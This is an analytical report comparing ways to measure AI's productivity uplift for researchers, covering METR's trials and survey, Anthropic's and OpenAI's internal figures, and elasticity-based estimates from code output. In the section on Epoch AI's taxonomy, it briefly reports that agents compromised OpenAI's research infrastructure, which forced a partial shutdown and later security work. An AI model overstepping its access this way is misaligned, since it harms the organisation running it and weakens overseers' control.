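### Other designs

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials and collected their remedies, which include standard sets of tasks, fixed versions of the models, and introducing a tool to different groups at different times. METR's own list includes higher pay, assigned tasks, and randomising developers rather than tasks. These designs differ in cost and in which basket of tasks, if any, they keep fixed. In its first trial, METR paid developers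 about $74,000 for 246 two-hour tasks at $150 an hour.

With a standard set of tasks, participants can't withhold any, and successive models are tested on the same work. But the set goes out of date, as base-year prices did in American GDP. A set written in 2024 would never include a dashboard. The same person also can't repeat a task with each new model, because they would be faster the second time even if the model were no better, so every round needs new people or a large stock of equivalent tasks. Reusing the old no-AI times would save money, but a published task may end up in a model's training data, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

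Randomising whole weeks or teams lets people choose their own basket of tasks to suit working with or without AI, so comparing what each group achieves would measure value uplift directly. But someone has to put a value on the results, and each week or team provides only one observation. A standard rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is 16σ²/δ², where σ is the usual variation in output and δ is the effect to detect. If a person's weekly output typically varies by 40 percent around its average and AI raises it by 20 percent, each group needs 16 × (0.4/0.2)², or 64 person-weeks. With the stricter significance threshold of 0.005, each group needs about 107.

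Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI takes even more person-weeks. If the output of everyone on an eight-person team rises and falls together, each team-week counts as a single observation, and the 64 person-weeks become 512. But assigning individuals could let AI's effects spread between groups, because colleagues share code and advice. If people alternate weeks with and without AI, those who know they will lose it on Monday will rush through the tasks that suit it on Friday. METR also expects that even more developers would decline to take part if they had to give up AI for all their work.

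Paying developers more to work without AI would keep their current basket of tasks in the experiment, including the ones they now withhold, so the result would be close to new-task uplift. This could become expensive, because a developer who spends 20 hours on a task that takes two hours with AI needs 18 extra hours of pay, or $2,700 at the first trial's rate. The developer may also have to delay work that matters more to them. Full participation would also bring the Cadillac tasks back into the estimate.

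The payment people demand to work without AI could itself be the measurement. METR asked a hypothetical question of this kind in its 2026 survey. A company could make the offer real by asking researchers for the smallest payment they would accept for a week without AI, then drawing an amount at random. Those who had asked for less than that amount would receive it and go without AI for the week. Researchers would have no reason to exaggerate, because the draw alone sets the amount they receive.

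The company could also offer hours of a colleague's help as compensation for working without AI. The researcher with the dashboards gets as much value from a 40-hour week with AI as from 65 hours without it, so about 25 hours of equally skilled help would make up for a week without AI. This design needs no list of tasks, and researchers state the value of AI directly. But their answers also depend on how much they enjoy working with AI, and those who misjudge their own speedup, as METR's developers did, will ask for the wrong amount.

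Comparing an older model with a newer one avoids most of these objections, since nobody has to work without AI. The comparison keeps this quarter's basket of tasks fixed and supplies one link of a chained index. The company can also reduce the effect of people's expectations by hiding which model they are using, at least until they recognise its style. If the newer model is far better, though, people may start withholding tasks again.

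The larger problem is imprecision. Four quarterly links, each as precise as METR's first trial, would give a yearly uplift with a 95 percent interval from 27 percent below the estimate to 36 percent above it. Paying participants would cost about $300,000. A company could get many more observations by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and comparing their work in the meantime, but the other teams would have to wait for a useful tool.

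## Surveys and transcript-based estimates of time saved

Randomised trials have become expensive because someone has to work without AI. Surveys only ask people to imagine doing so. Researchers can also collect coding agents' transcripts and have a model estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Both methods are cheap enough for an AI company to repeat every quarter, but they replace a measured no-AI time with a guess. Neither method holds the tasks fixed, so it takes some work to establish which tasks the estimates cover.

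### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. Three other questions were about value. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have delivered without AI.

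The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times for the value questions and 3 times for the speed question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people with AI take on quick tasks that aren't worth much, but it was surprised that the gap wasn't wider. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI speeds up nothing else, this person should answer the speed question with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, however little the website is worth. The speed question therefore roughly measures new-task uplift, and the value questions roughly measure value uplift.

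METR intended the answers about months and about the fraction of value to be reciprocals of each other, but they didn't match. Careless answers could explain this, but even correct answers would match only if value were proportional to time worked. Suppose last month's work would have taken two months without AI. With only one month and no AI, the respondent would have done the most valuable parts first and might have delivered 70 percent of the value. The correct answer to the months question would then be 2, while the correct answer to the fraction question would be 0.7, whose reciprocal is 1.43.

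The question about copies is closer to parallel uplift, so the number of copies should be higher than the number of months. METR did not clearly find this either, which makes it less likely that respondents were thinking carefully about how the questions differed.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

METR also asked about other years, using the same wording for each. The median respondent put the value of AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is suspicious because METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time.

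The developers in that trial thought their tasks had taken 20 percent less time with AI when they had taken 19 percent more, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.5. If the survey respondents overstated value by the same factor, the true range would be 0.9 to 1.3 instead of 1.4 to 2. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, since the tools have improved a lot and the respondents had used AI agents for seven months on average. But an error of that size would remove most of the reported gain.

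The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. METR recruited them from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2 percent of those it emailed took part. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains.

METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence that METR had found earlier, or corrected too much. They may also do work that AI helps less, or have less freedom to switch to work that it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' estimates are probably too high.

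METR then looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

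The survey also asked how much pay respondents would hypothetically give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29 percent of a month's salary. This is broadly consistent with the other answers, but METR considers it weak evidence. Claude estimated the salaries from employers and locations, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employees also have little reason to pay for a gain that goes mostly to their employer.

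### Anthropic's poll of 130 researchers

According to Anthropic, staff in its March 2026 poll compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with their output without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. In METR's survey, the median was 3 times for the speed question and at most 2 times for the value questions.

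That condition excludes projects that exist only because of AI, so it suggests using the old basket. An answer that followed it strictly would measure the uplift on old tasks, which is a lower bound on the gain in value. But the wording fixes only the kinds of projects, and the tasks within a project can change completely. The researcher who runs four experiments and builds sixteen dashboards may do all of it for a project that would have gone ahead without AI. This researcher could truthfully answer 1.25 for the experiments, 5 for everything produced, or 1.63 for its value, because "output" could mean any of these.

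METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would make the answers new-task uplifts. Anthropic's other description of the result, in the Mythos Preview system card (its report on the model's abilities and risks), makes this more plausible. It describes the comparison only as "relative to zero AI assistance" and omits the condition about projects. So the fourfold figure is best understood as an average over old projects and new tasks, in unknown proportions.

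Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than four, but doesn't say by how much. It expects this because many respondents may not have thought about the biases or the definition, and because METR has shown that developers overestimate their gains. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. Dividing four by the factor of 1.5 from METR's trial would leave an uplift of about 2.7, which is still large.

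Anthropic also reports in the system card that, in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Staff who answer a poll soon after getting a new model could easily misjudge its contribution to their own work in the same way.

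The trend across polls is also hard to interpret. In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that staff used Claude in 60 percent of their work and reported a productivity gain of 50 percent, or a factor of 1.5. A rise from 1.5 to 4 would be large, but better models may explain only part of it if the questions or respondents also changed.

### METR's criticism of a smaller survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Too few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, the framing of the questions was a problem, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like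 these.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options.

Anthropic later asked 18 people about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. With so few respondents, one miscounted answer matters. If the 18 were a random sample of staff, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who held this view would run from near zero to 27 percent. Four others thought there was an even chance that the model could do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

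### Estimating time from transcripts

Transcripts at least record what people did. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, and calculated a daily time savings factor for each person. This factor is the time the day's work with Claude Code would have taken without AI, divided by the time the person spent on it.

METR estimated the time spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed a message. A window counted only once, even if several agents were running. If someone types an instruction and then reads the result for half an hour, this method may count only ten minutes, which makes the time-savings factor too high. If someone checks on an agent for a few seconds every ten minutes, it counts the whole period, which makes the factor too low.

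METR used two models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o first summarised the agent's work, keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which parts had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce them. METR told it to leave out failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and time spent fixing trivial bugs that an experienced engineer would not have made.

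The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR notes that trials in which developers do one task at a time may miss gains from running agents in parallel.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates, 26 of them from people who had done the work. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. Averaging over thousands of transcripts largely cancels random errors, but not a tendency to estimate too high. Because the human figures were also estimates, the comparison shows only that GPT-5's estimates roughly match those of METR's staff. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day, and all gave figures below the model's central estimate.

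### From a time savings factor to an uplift

The time savings factor is a new-task uplift, because it is calculated from the tasks people chose to do with AI. It also covers only the work they did with Claude Code, which is probably where AI helped most. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the uplift for the whole day is 20/8, or 2.5. On the same schedule, factors of 1.5 and 13 would become 1.25 and 7.

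Even these are new-task uplifts, and some of the tasks would not have been worth doing by hand. One METR staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that three and a half were work they would not have done without AI. Those three and a half made up about 47 percent of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

If the same share applies to the researcher who codes for four hours, about 7.5 of the 16 hours that the coding would have taken by hand are extra work. That extra work took 1.9 hours with AI, assuming the same speedup throughout. The researcher could have spent those 1.9 hours on ordinary work by hand, so the extra work was presumably worth at least that much. Counting it as 1.9 hours instead of 7.5 lowers the factor for coding from 4 to 2.6 and the uplift for the whole day from 2.5 to 1.8.

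Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum value for the barely useful code that people at METR now produce. Most of them produce it less than 25 times faster than they could by hand, so it must be worth at least 4 percent as much as ordinary code that would take equally long to write by hand. That leaves a very wide range of possible values, and asking people which tasks they would have skipped narrows it much more.

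The research group Epoch AI also used models as judges to estimate how much engineering time it would have taken to build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without AI. It calls the implied uplift an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

### Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the whole economy

METR took its definition of the time savings factor from Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 study of ordinary chatbot use, which Anthropic published. Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task took with its help and how long a professional would have needed without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without its help, and that its help cut this by 80 percent.

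They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. For each task, they multiplied the logarithm of the speedup by the task's share of US wages, then added up the results. They assumed no gain for tasks that never appeared in the sample. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time, putting writing and maintaining code, for example, at 23 percent of a programmer's time.

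METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) condenses this into a short calculation. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11 percent of wages. Cutting the time by 80 percent makes these tasks 1/0.2, or 5, times faster. By Hulten's theorem, with an elasticity of 1, the gain in output is about

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.609 = 0.177

METR gives this as around 17 percent, but 0.177 is a change in logarithms, and the exact increase is 5<sup>0.11</sup> − 1, or 19 percent. Tamkin and McCrory assume that the whole economy takes ten years to adopt 2025 models, so the gain is 1.8 percent a year, which would roughly double the recent growth rate of American labour productivity.

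Claude's time estimates are the obvious weakness. On 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the times developers recorded (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. But it saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code. The transcripts also omit any time people spent checking or repairing the answer after the conversation ended. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, ranging from 56 percent to less than zero.

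### Substitution within a group of tasks

METR thinks the result is more likely to be too high than to be a lower bound like old-task uplift, even though O*NET's tasks reflect how people worked before AI. This is because each O*NET task is a group of tasks. One, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. People may switch to the documents in that group that AI speeds up most, as with the engineer's trivial pull requests.

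Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents. One hour goes to routine memos, which Claude makes five times faster. The other nine go to documents that depend on phone calls and paper files, and Claude doesn't help with these. With Claude, the worker still spends one hour on memos but finishes five times as many. The conversations contain only memos, so the measured speedup is 5, and Tamkin and McCrory's method applies it to all ten hours. If every group of tasks were like this one, the correct total gain would be about 1.8 percent (0.11 × 0.1 × ln 5) instead of 19 percent.

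A record of working time would not reveal the error, because the worker spends ten hours on documents both before and after. METR points out that an enormous observed speedup is compatible with almost no gain in value if people move far enough towards the tasks that AI speeds up. An AI company would make the same mistake if it sorted its own transcripts into "debugging" and "data analysis", then applied the average speedup for each to all the time its staff used to spend on it.

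### How the methods compare

| Method | Result | Basket | Source of the no-AI time | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, value questions | 1.4 to 2 | Left open; respondents judge the total value | Respondents | Too high |
| METR survey, speed question | 3 | Tasks people do now | Respondents | Too high as a measure of value |
| Anthropic poll | About 4 | Old kinds of projects, but any tasks within them | Respondents | Too high, by an unknown amount |
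| METR transcripts | 1.5 to 13 | Tasks people chose to do with Claude Code | GPT-5 | Too high, for value and for the whole job |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 1.17 to 1.19 | Pre-AI tasks, with speedups from current conversations | Claude | Too high from substitution within groups; too low where AI use left no record in the sample |

The last row is much lower than the others mainly because it averages over the whole economy, where most work involves no conversation with Claude. Tamkin and McCrory's factor of 5 for the tasks themselves is well within METR's range.

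Further studies could measure some of these errors. METR suggests estimating time savings from transcripts during a randomised trial, to see whether the estimates predict the measured uplift. It also wants to survey the same people again and compare the gains they report with their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. For the question about giving up AI, it proposes taking away some respondents' access for a month, and asking employers as well as employees what the tools are worth to them.

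METR advises AI companies to put the value questions to managers or to staff who study productivity, who may give less biased answers than people judging their own work. A manager can compare several people and knows which results the team ended up using. But managers also have to imagine what their team would have done without AI, and fewer of them can remember a recent quarter when the team worked without it.

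## Usage and output records from AI companies

Besides their staff's guesses, AI companies have logs of what people and agents do. OpenAI released two sets of figures from such logs in autumn 2026, and Anthropic released several during the year. The logs cover most of a research department's work with AI and cost little to collect. But they don't record how long the same research would have taken without AI, so estimating the uplift from them requires assumptions.

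OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. *The jagged frontier* groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. It lists three outputs: lines of code, experiments and an index of how capable OpenAI's models are. Since the aim of the research is better models, code and experiments are intermediate activity, and only the index measures output.

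| Group | Published figure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | OpenAI: 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in August 2026, 5.7 per researcher in October | Slower agents |
| Input | OpenAI: median agent use of over $600 per researcher per day in August, $2,400 in October | Models with higher prices |
| Activity | OpenAI: more experiments per experimenter in August than in any earlier month on record | More computing power, smaller experiments |
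| Activity | OpenAI: 46% unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, 23% in March | Easier tasks |
| Activity | Anthropic: Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, under 1% in February | A different list of tasks |
| Activity | Anthropic: code per engineer at 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter, over 45 times in the third | Longer or less useful code |
| Output | OpenAI: an index of its models' capability | More computing power |

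### Agent hours and spending

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. By October, the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news summary of the November report. By then, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the peak of an average day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

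Agents' running time is a poor measure of how much work they do. If a new model does the same job in half the time, the number of agent workdays falls. If three agents try to fix the same bug and one succeeds, the total includes the time all three spent.

OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers pay. The median value per researcher rose fourfold between mid-August and October, but it depends on price as well as quantity. A researcher who switches to a model that costs twice as much per word appears to use twice as much AI, even if the number of words stays the same. Use is also very uneven. In August, the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day, over eleven times the median.

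A survey in the November report comes closer to measuring value. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If the alternative was having no agents at all, these respondents think 60 percent of the team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them, a parallel uplift of 1/0.6, or 1.67. If every agent workday had been worth a human one, the October figure would imply a factor of 6.7. Together, the two figures imply that an agent workday is worth roughly an eighth of a human one. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median, the other is an average, and the trade was hypothetical.

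### Success rates when people delegate different tasks

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them and to estimate how long each task would take a person. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may bias the sample if success is easier to confirm on simple tasks. The September report counted tasks as successes even if a person had helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November report counts only tasks that agents finished unaided as successes, so the two reports' success rates are not comparable.

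Between March and October, the unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so both better models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise.

A changing mix can even reverse the trend. In this made-up example, researchers delegate 100 tasks in each month.

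| | March: tasks | March: success | October: tasks | October: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs | 80 | 60% | 30 | 80% |
| Writing new training code | 20 | 10% | 70 | 25% |
| All tasks | 100 | 50% | 100 | 41.5% |

The agents got better at both kinds of task, but their average success rate fell because researchers now trust them with harder work. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The success rate would have risen from 50 to 69 percent if the mix of tasks had stayed the same as in March, and from 25 to 41.5 percent if it had been October's mix all along. These two mixes are the same baskets as in old-task and new-task uplift.

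It is just as easy to mistake a change in the mix of tasks for an improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents always succeed at 75 percent of the monitoring and 10 percent of the coding. If monitoring grows from 20 to 55 percent of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 percent, the same increase OpenAI reported.

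OpenAI reduces this problem by comparing tasks of similar length, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. People's requests also appear to change over time. In an earlier study of Codex use, OpenAI found that the share of individual users who had asked for something that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Requests for more than eight hours' work grew fastest, from a low base.

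Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judges each session, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can also move the rates in the short term. If a company published the success rate and the number of tasks for each kind of task, readers could correct for these changes by applying a fixed mix.

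Even on a fixed mix of tasks, an agent's success rate doesn't measure uplift. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and delegating it to an agent takes 15 minutes of instruction and 30 minutes of checking. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23 percent, the task takes 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.06 hours on average, slightly longer than without AI. At 46 percent, it takes 2.37 hours, an uplift of 1.27. Doubling the success rate would therefore raise the researcher's speed on these tasks by about 29 percent.

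### Epoch AI's taxonomy of research work

Fixing the mix of tasks requires a list of categories. Epoch AI built one for frontier AI research, modelled on O*NET. As OpenAI describes it, the taxonomy has six phases:

- decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources;
- design research ideas and engineering specifications;
- build code and datasets;
- run training and evaluations, hardware, and the systems that serve models;
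- analyse experiments, models, deployment and outside work;
- communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

OpenAI used this taxonomy to sort the tokens (fragments of text) that its coding agents handled. In January 2026, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total.

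Counting agents' tokens shows where researchers use agents, but it can't distinguish new work from work that colleagues used to do. Over the same months, researchers posted fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. Much of the growth in agents' technical help may therefore be work that moved from people to agents. A record of both human and agent time would show this shift and how many hours it freed.

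The work inside a category can change too. "Monitoring runs" might once have meant an engineer checking a chart twice a day, and now mean an agent reading the logs every five minutes. An analyst who treats these as the same task and measures output by the number of checks would report an enormous gain. Counting runs that finished without losing a day to an undetected fault would be closer to what researchers want from monitoring.

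Some work may need a new category. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Securing a system against one's own agents could belong under building, running or analysing. If Epoch AI added a seventh phase for it, the other phases' shares would drop immediately, even though the work itself had not changed. Epoch AI could correct for this by classifying one quarter's work under both versions and using the overlap to link the old series to the new one.

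### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic uses a more detailed list of tasks for its automation index, which is part of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them under 542 headings at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

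Claude leads a task at AL4, which means it does most of the work from a broad instruction while people only supervise. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on over 90 percent. It did none of the work entirely alone.

The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. The result depends heavily on whether this means the time people spend now or the time they would need without AI. Suppose an engineer used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week on debugging. Claude now leads the debugging, and the engineer spends one hour supervising it and the other nine designing experiments. Claude leads 25 percent of the week's work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, and 2.5 percent if they are weighted by the new ones. An index based on current hours could stay low while Claude took over one task after another, because each task would lose most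 of its weight as Claude took the lead.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. If Claude builds a hundred dashboards that nobody would have built before, its share of the work can rise even though people still do all their old tasks. Anthropic's list dates from July 2026, so it includes tasks that exist only because of AI.

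The share is also a limited measure of speed. If the weights are pre-AI hours, people always need tasks in the same proportions, and the tasks Claude leads take no human time, the old work would take 74 percent as long, an uplift of 1.35. Claude's help on the other tasks would add to this, but the index doesn't measure how much time that help saves. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly. The trend will be easier to interpret if the company keeps rating the July list alongside any new one.

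### From eight times the code to a researcher uplift

Kwa makes the most detailed attempt to derive an uplift from a company's records. He starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and asks how much more research each person must be producing if they divide their time well.

His simplest estimate, √8 or 2.83, assumes that code took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. It comes from a Cobb-Douglas function, in which research value is the square root of the product of code and other work. This function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so researchers keep spending half their time on code however fast coding becomes.

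To test other elasticities, Kwa uses the constant-elasticity formula given earlier for value uplift. As before, coding took a share *s* of the week, AI makes it β times faster, and ε is the elasticity. Write *U* for researcher uplift, *M* for the increase in code and *s*′ for coding's new share of the week. Code output is coding time multiplied by coding speed, so

*M* = β × *s*′/*s*

As before, the ratio of coding time to other time is multiplied by β<sup>ε − 1</sup>, so coding's new share is

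*s*′ = *s* × β<sup>ε − 1</sup> ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* × β<sup>ε − 1</sup>)

By the formula for value uplift, the expression in the outer brackets equals *U*<sup>ε − 1</sup>. So *s*′/*s* is (β/*U*)<sup>ε − 1</sup>, and substituting this into the first equation gives

*M* = β<sup>ε</sup> × *U*<sup>1 − ε</sup>

If *M* and *s* are known, this equation and the uplift formula together determine β and *U* for any chosen elasticity. The table gives Kwa's results for 8 times the code, followed by the same calculation for 45 times.

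| Elasticity | 8×: coding speedup | 8×: time on code | 8×: uplift | 45×: coding speedup | 45×: time on code | 45×: uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

At 8 times the code, the elasticity hardly matters because two effects cancel. If code substitutes easily for other work, people move time into coding, so a smaller coding speedup is enough to explain the extra code. But any given speedup is then also worth more. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

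*s*(1 − *s*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (ε − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.39, and Anthropic's figure happened to be close to this. If the company had instead reported that coding was 8 times faster, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would have given uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5. Kwa therefore prefers to work from code output, which already reflects how people reallocated their time.

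Even with the cancellation, how much of the job was coding remains uncertain. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With an elasticity of 1, a coding share of 30 percent gives an uplift of 1.87 and a share of 70 percent gives 4.29. Varying the elasticity produces a much narrower range.

Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose each kind took half of coding time, and the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on routine code. If code output rose eightfold, routine code would have become 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.49. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 could be too low, since he assumes no gain outside coding. A speedup of 1.3 on the non-coding half of the job would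 raise the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Padding, low-value code and misplaced time

All these estimates assume that a line of code does as much as it did in 2024. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (between 1.22 and 2.57), an estimate Kwa calls "sketchy". If AI inflates Anthropic's line counts by the same factor, the true increase in code output is 4.4 times, and the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

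Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier. But if people no longer have time to read the code, they may not notice it getting longer than necessary. Anthropic could check by having AI remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, without changing what the code does, and comparing how much each sample shrinks.

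Well-written code can also be nearly useless, such as a carefully tested tool that hardly anyone needs. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI lets people easily produce code of very low value. A reader objected that this would require a large drop in code quality at Anthropic, but it wouldn't if the low-value code were well written. Kwa's formula allows for extra code being worth less than the first lines, but people may be doing more low-value tasks than it predicts. If half of the eightfold total were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the useful increase would be 4.4 times and the simple uplift 2.1.

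The assumption that people divide their time well matters most, because the calculation infers the value of code from their choices. Suppose AI makes coding 5.7 times faster and researchers raise the share of their time spent on it from 50 to 70 percent. They then produce eight times as much code and 60 percent as much other work. If they made the change because code substitutes easily for other work, with an elasticity of 1.5, their uplift is 2.86. If the elasticity is 1 and they made it because coding has become fun, their uplift is √(8 × 0.6), or 2.19. The records would be the same in both cases. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to write too much code, but they might still do so because they enjoy it.

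Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that around half of the rest might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.58. Rush also worries that the average could change if salespeople start programming or occasional contributors stop, because Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have a large effect.

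Rush's figures are guesses, but nothing Anthropic has published rules them out. The calculation shows that if the extra code is as useful as the old code, it is hard to avoid concluding that the uplift is large. Whether researchers have reached an uplift of more than 2 depends on the quality of the code, which only Anthropic can check.

### The method at 45 times

The third-quarter figure also appears in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief by the Chinese financial site 金融界 on Anthropic's amended stock-market filing. With half the time spent on code, this figure gives an uplift between 3.7 and 12.2, depending on the elasticity. Near an elasticity of 1, the estimate is about forty times as sensitive to the elasticity as it is with 8 times the code.

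Records of working time would narrow this down. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean that coding had become 550 times faster and took 4 percent of the working week, while an elasticity of 2 would mean that it took 96 percent. Anthropic would need to count the time engineers spend directing agents and reviewing the agents' code as coding, since hardly anyone there still types code themselves.

The jump itself may also be unreliable. Code per engineer grew by a factor of 1.4 from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by a factor of 5.6 from the second to the third. If these figures are taken at face value, the simple formula implies that researchers were 2.4 times as productive in the third quarter as in the second. But the earlier figure counts merged lines and the later one counts code contributed, which may be different measures. One automated rewrite of a large program could also add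 a great many lines with little effect on research.

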